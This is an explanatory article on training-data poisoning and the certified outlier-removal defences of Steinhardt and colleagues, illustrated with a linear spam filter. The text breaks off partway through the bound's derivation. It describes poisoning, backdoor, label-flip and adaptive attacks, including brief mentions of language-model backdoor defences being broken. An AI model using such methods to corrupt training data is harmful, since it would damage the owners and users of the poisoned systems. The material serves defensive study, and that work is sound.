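# Certified defences against training-data poisoning by outlier removal

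## How does poisoning training data differ from attacking a finished model?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the examples it learns from. The attacker slips false examples into the training set, and the model trained on them alongside the honest ones makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. This is possible because many systems learn from material that strangers supply, such as product reviews, insurance claims or the e-mails that users mark as spam. An attacker may need only a new user account, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Collections scraped from the web have a similar weakness. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites work on image collections such as LAION-400M, which index material hosted on other people's websites. Some of those web domains had expired,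 and an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the collection by buying them.

An obvious remedy is data sanitisation, which means deleting the training points that look wrong and training on the rest. For such defences, Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to compute a certificate, an approximate upper bound on the damage that any attacker within stated limits could do. The bound depends on exactly how the learner trains and what the attacker may change, both of which a spam filter can illustrate.

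### A spam filter as a linear classifier

In supervised classification, a program receives examples with their correct answers and fits a rule that predicts the answer for new cases. Steinhardt and colleagues trained a spam filter this way on 4,137 e-mails from the Enron spam corpus, 30% of them spam. They turned each e-mail into a vector x with one entry for each of 5,166 distinct words. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

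A linear classifier has one weight per word, and the weights together form the vector θ. The score of an e-mail is the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩, which here is the sum of the weights of its words. A positive score means "spam". If "prize" has weight 0.9, "free" has 0.8 and "meeting" has −1.2, an e-mail containing "free" and "prize" scores 1.7. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.5, which is still spam, but only narrowly.

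Training means choosing the weights, and for that the learner needs a measure of how badly a given θ does on a given example. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, uses the hinge loss:

```
ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)
```

A spam e-mail with a score of 1.7 has a hinge loss of 0. One with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5, although the filter classifies it correctly, because the hinge loss also penalises correct classifications with too small a margin. A legitimate e-mail with a score of 0.5 is misclassified and has a loss of 1.5. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss can never fall below the share of examples that the filter gets wrong (the 0/1 error).

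The training loss is the sum of the hinge loss over the training set, and the SVM picks the θ that minimises it, usually with a penalty on large weights. The SVM minimises hinge loss rather than the number of errors because hinge loss is convex in θ, so a search cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. The filter's owner cares about test error, which is the share of mistakes on e-mails not used in training. Without poison, the Enron filter classified 97% of test e-mails correctly.

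### Changing the message or changing the filter

A spammer who faces a finished filter can rewrite the message to get past it. For example, the spammer could add "meeting" and another innocent word, such as "agenda" with weight −0.9, to the "free prize" e-mail. This lowers its score from 1.7 to −0.4, and the filter lets it through. This is called an evasion attack, or test-time attack. The spammer has changed one input after training but hasn't changed the weights, so the filter treats everyone else's mail as before.

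Poisoning happens before the model is trained. The attacker contributes training e-mails full of words like "free" and "prize" but labelled as honest. When the owner trains the filter on these along with the other examples, it learns lower weights for the two words. An unaltered "free prize" message may then pass, whoever sends it, until somebody retrains the filter on better data. *SAGE* also notes that evasion manipulates inputs without corrupting the model, while poisoning can have long-lasting effects on the model's behaviour. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) tries both attacks on SVMs and assumes that a poisoning attacker does not alter the test data.

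The defender also has different things to examine. Against evasion, the defender has a model trained on sound data and can inspect the suspicious message as it arrives. A defender against poisoning has plenty of time to study the whole training set before any harm is done, but the false examples are unmarked and there may be no trustworthy model to compare them with. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists other things a defender may or may not have: a separate set of clean validation data, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. A firm that outsources all its training may never see the data the contractor really used.

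### The attacker and the defender as players in a game

Steinhardt and colleagues state the problem as a game in three moves.

1. n clean points come from the true data distribution p*. They form the clean dataset D_c.
2. The attacker looks at D_c and chooses a set D_p of εn poisoned points to add.
3. The defender trains on D_c ∪ D_p, obtains a model θ̂ and suffers the test loss L(θ̂), the expected hinge loss on a new point from p*.

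The attacker wants L(θ̂) high and the defender wants it low. The poison fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. For the Enron filter, ε = 0.03 means about 124 added e-mails, and ε = 0.3 means about 1,241, or 23% of the enlarged training set.

The attacker in this game knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm in full. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) also gives the attacker the test set. Few real attackers know so much. Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that security engineers consider it poor practice to rely on secrecy, and that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. An attacker who lacks the training data can also collect a substitute sample from the same source and use it to plan the attack. For a certificate, the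 most important reason to assume an all-knowing attacker is that a limit on what that attacker can achieve also limits every attacker who knows less and has the same moves available.

The attacker may add training points but may not edit or delete existing ones. This assumption fits systems that constantly take in new data, where changing old records would require breaking into the database first. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave the same reason in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. In their example, a malware detector is trained on samples collected from web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attacks), and an attacker can supply samples to these sources. The assumption has limits, which affect where the bound applies.

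The game lets the attacker choose the labels of the added points as well as their contents, an advantage that a real attacker may not have. Biggio and colleagues call this assumption an important practical limitation of their own attack. A spam filter takes its labels from users, so an attacker can send any message but cannot be sure that recipients will label it as the attack requires.

### Why poisoning is harder to analyse

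Attacking a finished linear spam filter takes a simple calculation because the weights are fixed. The spammer finds the words with the most negative weights and adds as many of them as possible without spoiling the message. The defender can do the same calculation to find how far a given number of added words could push the score.

Poison has no effect on any prediction except through the model that comes out of training. The attacker therefore has to solve this:

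```
choose D_p to maximise   L(θ̂)
where   θ̂ = the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(θ; x, y)
            over all points (x, y) in D_c ∪ D_p
```

The second line is the defender's whole training problem, nested inside the attacker's, which makes this a bilevel problem. To learn the effect of one added e-mail, the attacker must work out how it changes the trained weights, which depends on every other e-mail in the set, including the rest of the poison. Cinà and colleagues note that the two objectives also conflict, since the inner one minimises a loss while the outer one maximises a loss on data from the same distribution. Koh and colleagues describe the problem as intractable to solve exactly, and even local searches that gradually improve the poison are slow.

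This difficulty slows the attacker down, but it also prevents the defender from computing the worst case directly. An attacker only needs to find one poisoned set that does a lot of damage, whereas a defender who wants a guarantee has to bound the damage from every possible set of εn points.

### Kinds of poisoning attack

Poisoning attacks can be indiscriminate or targeted. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the error on test data generally, and Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack. In an early example, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an adversary with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's output on particular inputs and leave its other behaviour largely unchanged. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues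 also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving specific e-mails, and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the data so that the trained model approves their loan.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts training examples that contain a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and carry a chosen label. The model then gives that label to any later input containing the trigger. A backdoor attack combines training-time and test-time attacks, because the attacker has to tamper with both the training set and the test input.

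Attacks also differ in how they change the examples. A label-flip attack changes only the labels. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) shows how to choose the most damaging flips under a fixed budget. A clean-label attack keeps the labels and slightly alters the contents, which suits settings where human reviewers check or assign the labels. *SAGE* rates clean-label attacks as stealthier because each poisoned example still agrees with its label. Any of these methods can serve more than one aim. The loan applicant's attack, for instance, is targeted and changes only labels.

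Researchers have since studied poisoning in deep networks and language models. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate concerns indiscriminate attacks on classifiers, where the attacker can choose both the contents and the label of each added point.

### How much damage one point can do

Steinhardt and colleagues trace the study of poisoning against classifiers to the 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, though the SpamBayes work came earlier. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already examined tampered labels in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011). Their 2012 paper added a way to optimise the contents of a poisoned point against an SVM.

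The attacker copies a training example from one class and flips its label, then uses a derivative to find which direction to move the copy to most increase the hinge loss on a held-out validation set. This derivative exists because the SVM's solution changes smoothly when a training point moves a little, as long as the same points still determine the boundary. The attacker moves the point a small step in that direction, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising noticeably.

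Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0), with 100 training images. In the runs they display, a single added point, a poison fraction of 1%, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error from flipping the label alone. The training set was tiny, though, and these runs are illustrations rather than averages. When they repeated the attack many times with more points, the error rose steadily with the share of poison but varied considerably between runs.

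The paper also notes that, for a linear SVM, the validation error surface has no upper limit, so the attack has to stop when the point strays too far from the training data. The researchers chose that cutoff themselves.

Suppose the spam filter counts how often each word occurs, with no maximum. Let μ be the average of all the spam e-mails in the clean training set. The attacker adds one e-mail, R times μ, and labels it honest. If the filter gives spam an average score of s, with s above zero, this one e-mail costs 1 + Rs in hinge loss. Now compare a filter whose weights are all zero. Every score is 0, every example costs exactly 1, and the total over n clean points and the poisoned one is n + 1. Training picks the filter with the smallest total, so the trained filter cannot cost more than that. It follows that 1 + Rs ≤ n + 1, or

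```
s ≤ n / R
```

With the 4,137 Enron e-mails and R at one million, the average score of spam cannot exceed about 0.004. The average hinge loss on the training spam is then at least 0.996, nearly the same as for a filter whose weights are all zero. A penalty on large weights would not help, because the penalty is zero for that filter. More clean data helps only in proportion to its amount, and the attacker can cancel the gain by raising R.

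In *Resilient Linear Classification*, Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) prove more generally that for any linear classifier trained with a convex loss, including SVMs and logistic regression, there are datasets on which tampering with one training point makes the trained model misclassify an entire class of the clean data. Their attacker replaces a point instead of adding one, and the theorem covers the worst dataset, so it does not mean that every filter is this fragile. They trace the weakness to the loss function. If the learner instead minimises the number of errors, an extreme point adds no more to the loss than any other error, and on their analysis the attacker must tamper with at least half of the smaller class to get the same result. However, that loss is not convex, so the best weights are no longer easy to find.

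The calculation for the spam filter also fails if R cannot grow. A filter that records only whether a word is present, as the Enron one did, caps every entry of x at 1, which limits how extreme any e-mail can be. If the features have no such limit, the defender can impose one by discarding any training point that lies too far from the others.

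## Why seek a proven bound instead of testing known attacks?

Steinhardt and colleagues argue that a defence's success against known attacks cannot rule out failure against a new one, because the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless. For example, a defender could test a filter that discards far-away points by poisoning a clean dataset with every attack in the literature, training on whatever passes the filter and measuring the test error. Even if the error barely rose, a new attack might still raise it sharply.

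### Lower and upper bounds on damage

The argument for a proven bound uses W, the highest test error that any attacker within the rules could cause for a given dataset, defence and poison fraction.

1. Every attack that somebody tries produces some error, and W is at least that high. Tests therefore give a lower bound on W.
2. An attack that nobody has tried might do more damage, so tests give no upper bound unless they cover every possible attack.
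3. A determined attacker will look for the most harmful attack and has no reason to choose one from the defender's list.
4. To promise that the error stays below some level, the defender needs an upper bound on W, and that has to come from a proof about all the allowed attacks.

In one experiment by Steinhardt and colleagues, on handwritten 1s and 7s with a poison fraction of 0.3, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and the certified upper bound was 7%. Suppose the worst of those attacks reached exactly 4%. If the certificate's assumptions hold, W lies between 4% and 7%, so the defence is good enough for a defender who can tolerate 8%. The tests have already shown that it isn't good enough for one who can tolerate only 3%. A defender whose limit is 5% doesn't know yet. A new attack that reached 6% would show that the defence is inadequate, but more attacks that reached only 2%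 wouldn't narrow the range, and only a better proof could lower the 7% bound.

A low test result can also mean either that the defence is strong or that the search for an attack was poor. Steinhardt and colleagues ran two older methods against the same filter: label flipping and a gradual search like the one Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used. Both did clearly less damage than the attack produced by computing the certificate, so testing only those two would have made the filter look safer than it was. Label flipping seemed too weak, and the gradual search seemed to get stuck.

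### What happened to defences that had passed their tests

Researchers have the most experience of this problem with test-time defences for image classifiers, where the attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each had been presented as robust against an attacker who knows the whole model. They kept to the limits that each original paper had set on the attacker, and they got past six defences completely and a seventh partially.

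The usual attack calculates which small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's loss, makes that change and repeats. All seven defences made this calculation useless, for example by rounding the input or adding randomness, so the attack stalled, but the harmful images still existed. One defence turned the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, and its designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt steps in this encoding with a smooth approximation when calculating how to change the pixels, and accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on changes. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but averaging over the random choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

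These attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attackers designed them after the defence was complete, using their knowledge of how it worked. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial images, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness their designers had claimed. That is encouraging, but it shows only that they failed to find a better attack. They also left out two defences that came with proofs, so their count does not show how certified defences would have fared.

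*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites a later study in which similar methods broke all 13 defences examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences for language models. Most had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but adapted attacks broke all 12.

These are all test-time defences, so they bear on poisoning only by analogy, although Nasr and colleagues cite similar failures among poisoning and backdoor defences. The closest large survey is *SoK* (2025), in which Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They found that researchers almost never test these defences against an attacker who knows about them. Over 73% of the defences had been tried on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, another collection of small, simple images. When Abad and colleagues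 re-ran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) similarly criticises many tests of poisoning defences for using poison chosen at random or by a simple rule of thumb, which can drastically underestimate the danger. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed adaptive attacks on data sanitisation itself.

Weak defences may also become harder to identify. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that outside researchers have bypassed more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks. It predicts fewer such re-tests for large language models, because the models are expensive to run and the available attacks are inefficient.

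### Security by design

Biggio, Fumera and Roli had already argued in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014) that designers should not wait for attacks to happen. Spam filtering, they wrote, had become a reactive arms race in which spammers study the filter and evade it, the designer retrains it on the new spam, and the spammers start again. They called for "security by design", in which the designer writes down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, simulates the most relevant attacks and prepares countermeasures before the system is deployed.

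They expected a modest benefit. Attackers would need more time and skill for each new attack, so the system would stay secure for longer. But their method is still a form of testing, since the designer has to think of each attack before simulating it.

Steinhardt and colleagues quote this call in their conclusion and try to remove that limitation. A certificate also starts from a written description of the attacker, but it bounds the damage from every attack the description allows. In their game, these attacks are all the sets of εn points that can pass the filter, and there are infinitely many if the features are real numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the method to compare defences at the design stage, because the calculation needs clean data, which the owner of a running system presumably doesn't have.

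### An older limit on learning from corrupted data

Proofs about malicious training data are much older than this work. Kearns and Li studied the subject in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which first appeared as an extended abstract in 1988. In their model, a learner asks for examples one at a time. With probability β, an adversary with unlimited computing power supplies whatever example it likes in place of an honest one. The learner must find a rule whose error on each class is below a target α, and must do so with high probability whatever distribution the honest examples come from. Kearns and Li proved that this is impossible unless

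```
β < α / (1 + α)
```

For a target error α of 10%, the adversary's share β of all the examples must be less than about 9.1%. In other words, the poison fraction, ε = β / (1 − β), must be smaller than α.

The proof constructs two situations that no learner can tell apart. Suppose 110 e-mails are labelled spam and 110 are labelled honest, and each pile contains 90 obvious cases, 10 newsletters and 10 invoices. In the first situation, newsletters are spam and invoices are honest, and an attacker has added 10 invoices to the spam pile and 10 newsletters to the honest pile. In the second, newsletters are honest and invoices are spam, and the attacker has added 10 newsletters to the spam pile and 10 invoices to the honest pile. The piles look the same in both situations. If the learner guesses wrong, it misclassifies a tenth of the real spam and a tenth of the real honest mail. The attacker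 needed only 20 poisoned e-mails for 200 clean ones, a poison fraction of 0.1. Collecting twice as much mail doubles every number, so the learner still can't tell which situation it is in.

The theorem holds for any learning method and any amount of computing time, provided the class of possible rules allows two such conflicting explanations. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) cites it for the principle that, in several adversarial models, no learner's error can go much below the noise rate.

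At a poison fraction of 0.3, then, no learner can guarantee an error below 30% on every distribution. This does not contradict a certificate of 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s, because the theorem concerns the worst distribution and the certificate covers only one dataset. The filter in that experiment was also given the true average of each class, which Kearns and Li's learner is not. Kearns and Li also prove that a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible, in a large enough sample, will meet the target error α as long as β is below α/4. At a poison fraction of 0.3, β is about 0.23, so this guarantees only an error below roughly 92%. That guarantee holds for every distribution, but it is too weak to be useful to the owner of a particular spam filter.

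Many theoretical results are also asymptotic, which means they describe how a quantity grows and leave out constant factors. For example, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner facing malicious noise needs at least on the order of

```
α / Δ² + d / Δ
```

examples. Here Δ is the distance between the actual noise rate and Kearns and Li's limit, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. For the Enron filter, d is 5,166, the number of its weights. With α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the expression comes to about 518,000. If the missing constant is 1, the 4,137 Enron e-mails are far too few. If it is 0.001, the requirement is only about 518 e-mails, and the result doesn't rule out that 4,137 are enough. Steinhardt and colleagues make the same complaint about later work on robust learning, which offers good asymptotic performance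 for specific algorithms, under assumptions about the data, but no numerical guarantee for a given dataset and defence.

### The case for testing

Unlike certification, testing works on any system that somebody can train and attack, including the many for which nobody has a proof. A successful attack also proves that the defence can fail and shows the designer where.

Proven bounds can be loose. On the spam data and on a set of film reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues found a wide gap between their upper bound and the best attack they could construct. Test-time certificates have a similar problem. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, one leading method typically covers only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

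A certificate also covers only the types of attack it is defined for. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a guarantee against small pixel changes is unlikely to cover a rotated image. They worry that people who hear "guaranteed" will see no need for other protection. The same could happen with poisoning, since a bound on the damage from added points does not cover an attacker who edits existing records.

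Another of their objections does not apply to Steinhardt and colleagues' bound. Test-time certificates usually promise that a prediction will stay the same if the input changes slightly, even if that prediction is wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same answer would therefore be certified on every input. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the loss measured against the correct labels, so a useless classifier cannot get a good certificate in this way.

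Proofs also restrict the choice of learner. Cullen and colleagues note that some test-time methods work only with certain network designs and need much more computation as the model grows. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound requires a convex loss, which excludes ordinary neural networks. With a non-convex loss, the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum that the bound doesn't account for. For language models, even stating the problem is difficult. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that certified defences were possible for classifiers because researchers could define an error and limit what the attacker might change. For language models, they say, "harmful output" has no formal definition and the possible inputs have no natural limit.

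These are good reasons not to demand a certificate for every system, and where none is available, a serious adaptive attack is the best evidence. But failed attacks, however many, still don't establish an upper bound.

### A bound and an attack together

A defender can use both. Suppose a certificate bounds the error at 40%. On its own, the bound could be that high because the defence is weak or because the proof is loose. If an attack covered by the certificate causes 38% error, the defence is weak, and a better proof could lower the bound by at most two percentage points. If the best known attack causes only 5% error, either explanation is still possible, and it is worth looking for both a tighter proof and a stronger attack.

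The defender can also use the attack to check the certificate. If an allowed attack causes more damage than the certified maximum, either an assumption has failed or the calculation contains a mistake.

Steinhardt and colleagues' method computes an upper bound on the training loss together with a candidate attack, a concrete set of poisoned points. The difference between the bound and the training loss that these points cause is called the duality gap. On their two image datasets, with a filter that the poison could not influence, the gap was nearly zero. No other set of points could have raised the training loss much further, so a defender who wanted a lower worst case would have had to change the filter or the learner.

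## How does a defender decide which points to discard?

A defender who sanitises training data has to find the poisoned points without knowing what they look like. The usual approach assumes that poisoned samples typically differ from samples that no attacker controls, as the US standards agency, NIST (2025), states in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The defender therefore scores every training point for how unusual it is and discards the points with the highest scores.

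According to Koh and colleagues, the term "data sanitization" entered machine learning in 2008, when *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues) proposed a way to clean the training data of network anomaly detectors. These programs learn what is normal from recorded traffic and raise an alarm at anything else. If the recording contains an attack, the detector learns to treat it as normal.

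Cretu and colleagues divided 300 hours of real traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, or "micro-model", on each of the 100 slices. All 100 micro-models then judged each packet in a further 100 hours of traffic. The researchers removed a packet if the share of micro-models that flagged it exceeded a threshold V, and they trained the final detector on the rest. The method depends on each attack being brief, so that only a few micro-models have learned to accept it. On one web server, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attack packets after training on raw traffic and all of them after training on filtered traffic, while false alarms rose only from 0.07% to 0.10%. With V at 0.35, the method keeps a packet if at least 65% of the micro-models accept it. When the researchers put the same attack packet into every slice at that setting, detection fell to 29%.

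### The feasible set

Filters for classifiers can also use the labels. Steinhardt and colleagues describe such a filter by its feasible set F, which contains every labelled point (x, y) that the defender would keep. The defender then works in two steps:

```
1. Keep    S = (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F
2. Train   θ̂ = the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(θ; x, y)
               over all points (x, y) in S
```

For a spam filter, F includes e-mails that nobody has written yet. The attacker has to choose poison from F, because anything outside it is discarded before it reaches the learner. The same e-mail can be in F when labelled "spam" but not when labelled "honest".

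Koh and colleagues explain that a defender might expect this to help because poison that closely resembles the clean data will hardly change the model. An attacker therefore wants points that differ from the clean data, and F limits how much they can differ. In their version, each filter has a score function s(x, y) and a threshold τ for each class, and F consists of the points that score below their class's threshold.

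### Spheres and slabs

Steinhardt and colleagues use two filters based on the class centroids. In the formulas below, μ_y is the centroid of the point's own class and μ_−y is the centroid of the other class.

```
sphere:   ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y
slab:     |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y
```

The sphere defence keeps a point if its straight-line distance from its class centroid is at most r_y. The slab defence measures only the point's offset from that centroid along the line joining the two class centroids, so it keeps the points between two parallel planes. It applies its threshold to an inner product, which equals this offset multiplied by the distance between the centroids. A threshold of 8 therefore allows an offset of up to 2 if the centroids are 4 apart, but only 1 if they are 8 apart.

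Suppose the positive centroid is (2, 0), the negative centroid is (−2, 0), and both classes have r = 3 and s = 8. Three points arrive with the label +1:

| Point | Distance from (2, 0) | Slab score | Sphere (limit 3) | Slab (limit 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 4 | pass | pass |
| (−0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 10 | pass | fail |
| (2, 5) | 5 | 0 | fail | pass |

For (−0.5, 0), the difference from the centroid is (−2.5, 0), and its inner product with (4, 0) is −10. This point is closer to the negative centroid than to its own, so its label is suspicious. It still passes the sphere test, which depends only on its distance of 2.5 from its own centroid and ignores that it lies straight towards the other class.

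The point (2, 5) passes the slab because it has moved only at right angles to the line between the centroids, and (2, 5000) would pass for the same reason. A slab alone therefore doesn't stop the attacker from using extreme points, which is why Koh and colleagues consider the sphere (they call it the L2 defence) essential.

The label also affects the result. If the point (1, 2) is labelled −1, it fails both tests because it is 3.6 from the negative centroid and has a slab score of 12.

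Steinhardt and colleagues keep only the points that pass both filters. In the example, the feasible set for positive points is the part of the disc of radius 3 around (2, 0) where the first coordinate is between 0 and 4.

This combination can still leave an attacker a lot of room when there are many features. Suppose the honest points of one class have 10,000 features, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical honest point is then √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10 away from the centroid, so the radius can't be much below 10 without excluding nearly all the honest data. But an attacker can then start with a point at the centroid and move one feature by almost 10, which is nearly 100 standard deviations. The slab stops this only if the two centroids differ enough in that feature.

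### Loss, subspaces and neighbours

Koh and colleagues also study three filters that don't use centroids:

```
training loss:       s(x, y) = ℓ(θ₀; x, y)
                     θ₀ = the model trained on all the data, unfiltered

low-rank subspace:   s(x, y) = ‖(I − BBᵀ)x‖
                     columns of B = the top k right singular vectors
                     of the data matrix

nearest neighbours:  s(x, y) = distance from x to its k-th nearest
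                     neighbour in the data
```

With the training-loss filter, the defender trains on all the data, discards the points with the highest loss, and retrains. For a linear model this resembles the slab, except that the defender learns the direction from the data instead of taking it from the centroids. The hinge loss is also one-sided. If θ₀ is (0.5, 0), the point (−0.5, 0) with label +1 has a loss of 1.25 and looks suspicious, but the point (100, 0) with the same label has a loss of 0 and passes, although the slab would exclude it. The poison also influences θ₀, so the first model may already fit the poisoned points well.

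The subspace filter assumes that honest data varies mainly in a few directions. In e-mails, for example, "invoice" and "payment" often occur together. The singular vectors in B are the directions that account for most of the data, and the score is the length of the part of x that they leave unexplained. Koh and colleagues use the smallest k that leaves about 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained. If the subspace in the two-dimensional example is the horizontal axis, (2, 5) scores 5 and (−0.5, 0) scores 0. But (−100, 0) also scores 0, because position within the subspace doesn't affect the score.

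The nearest-neighbour filter, for which Koh and colleagues set k = 5, makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. A small group of unusual but honest e-mails may be too far from the centroid to pass the sphere test but still pass this one because they resemble one another. Six identical poisoned e-mails also pass because each has five neighbours at distance zero.

Neither the subspace score nor the nearest-neighbour score depends on the label y, so an attacker can copy an honest e-mail and flip its label without making it more unusual by either score.

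### Inputs that cannot exist

The defender can reject some points without any statistics. An e-mail cannot contain the word "prize" −3 times or 0.4 times, so a training point with such an entry must be false. Koh and colleagues make these input constraints part of F. Every word count in the Enron e-mails and IMDB film reviews must be a non-negative whole number, and every pixel value in the handwritten digits must be between 0 and 1. The features of their other image dataset, Dogfish, come from a neural network, so the researchers allow them to take any real value.

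A point that meets these constraints can still look absurd to a person. For instance, a poisoned e-mail may have word counts that don't fit any grammatical sentence. Koh and colleagues accept this because they are interested in datasets too large for anyone to inspect by hand.

Someone computing an upper bound can safely leave a constraint out. This makes F larger and gives the attacker more options, so a bound for the larger set also covers the smaller one. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored the limits on pixel values in their image experiments for simplicity. For text, they describe features that record only whether a word is present, but their constraint allows any non-negative whole number. However, leaving out constraints may make the bound too pessimistic, and the matching attack may contain points that nobody could submit.

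### Where to put the threshold

A defender usually chooses a filter's cutoff by deciding how much data to discard. Steinhardt and colleagues set their thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which removes the most unusual 30%. If the sphere and the slab each remove 30%, together they remove between 30% and 60%, depending on how many of the same points they exclude.

Koh and colleagues remove only 5% of each class, counted over the full training set, including the poison. With a poison fraction of 0.03, the Enron training set contains about 4,261 e-mails, so the defender discards about 213. Even if those include all 124 poisoned e-mails, the other 89 are honest. If all the poison passes the filter, all 213 discarded e-mails are honest.

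A lower threshold restricts the attacker more but also discards more honest data. The honest points it discards are the most unusual ones, such as legitimate e-mails in a language that few of the users write, so the trained model may do badly on similar messages. Heavy filtering can also undermine the certificate, which relies on the assumption that discarding honest outliers makes little difference to the model.

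The trade-off between removing poison and keeping clean data is worst when the poison looks ordinary. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on targeted attacks against image-recognition networks, reports an outlier filter that discarded 10% of the images it examined. On average over six runs, it removed 248 poisoned images and 252 clean ones, whereas random deletion would have removed 200 and 300. Doubling the share to 20% removed another 219 poisoned images and 281 clean ones. The figures imply that about 2,000 of the 5,000 images examined were poisoned, so most of the poison remained. These attacks are very different from indiscriminate poisoning of a linear classifier, but they show how little a stricter threshold can achieve when the outlier score barely separates poisoned data from clean data.

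### Where the filter gets its information

The defender has to know the centroids to use a sphere or a slab. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish defences by whether the poison can influence such information.

In a fixed defence, the poisoned data cannot change F. For example, a defender can accept only text documents whose words all appear on an approved list. A defender can also build a fixed filter from data the attacker could not corrupt. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) uses a clean initial dataset to set up sphere and slab filters, which the attacker knows but cannot change.

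Trusted data makes other filters possible. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who devised the SpamBayes attack, proposed testing how each new example affects a trained model. In NIST's description, the defender excludes an example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Koh and colleagues also mention a nearest-neighbour filter by Paudice and colleagues that measures distances only to trusted points. Six copies of a poisoned e-mail would no longer protect one another from that filter, because none of them counts as a trusted neighbour. However, trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and a defender who had enough of it could train on it alone.

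Without trusted data, the defender has to estimate the centroids from the full training set, including the poison. This is called a data-dependent defence, and Koh and colleagues use all five of their filters in this form. The attacker can choose poison that shifts the estimated centroids and so changes F.

An oracle defence is a fixed defence that uses the true centroids of the distribution p*. Nobody knows p* exactly, so nobody can build one, but Steinhardt and colleagues analyse oracles because a successful attack on one suggests that real filters are vulnerable too. A defender who estimates the centroids from poisoned data has worse information than the oracle, and the attacker can also shift those estimates. If poison can do serious damage even when the centroids are exactly right, better estimates won't solve the problem.

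An attack that defeats the oracle is a reason for concern about real filters, but it doesn't prove that they fail. A filter that uses estimated centroids could happen to exclude the points that defeat the oracle, and a filter that measures something other than distance from the centroids might do better. A strong oracle doesn't show that the corresponding real filter is safe either, because the points an attacker adds can move the estimated centroids but not the oracle's.

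## How can one bound cover every possible attack?

The defender can't train on every poisoned set that would pass the filter to see which does the most damage. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this search by changing the attacker's goal from raising the test loss to raising the training loss. This problem is much easier to solve, and the highest training loss the attacker can cause is an approximate upper bound on the highest test loss. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a framework for certifying training without such approximations.

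The derivation is simplest for a fixed defence. A data-dependent one needs a more complicated calculation.

### From test loss to training loss

Two averages are enough to state the derivation:

```
C(θ) = (1/n) × sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over the clean points
P(θ) = (1/n) × sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over the poisoned points in F
```

Both sums are divided by n, the number of clean points. If all εn poisoned points lie in F, P(θ) equals ε times their average loss. For example, if ε = 0.1 and the average loss is 3, then P(θ) = 0.3.

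Steinhardt and colleagues take three steps to get from L(θ̂), the test loss of the defender's trained model θ̂, to a quantity they can compute.

1. They replace the test loss L(θ̂) with the clean training loss C(θ̂). The clean points came from the true distribution p*, so with enough of them, and a limit on the size of the weights, the average loss on them should be close to the expected loss on a new point.
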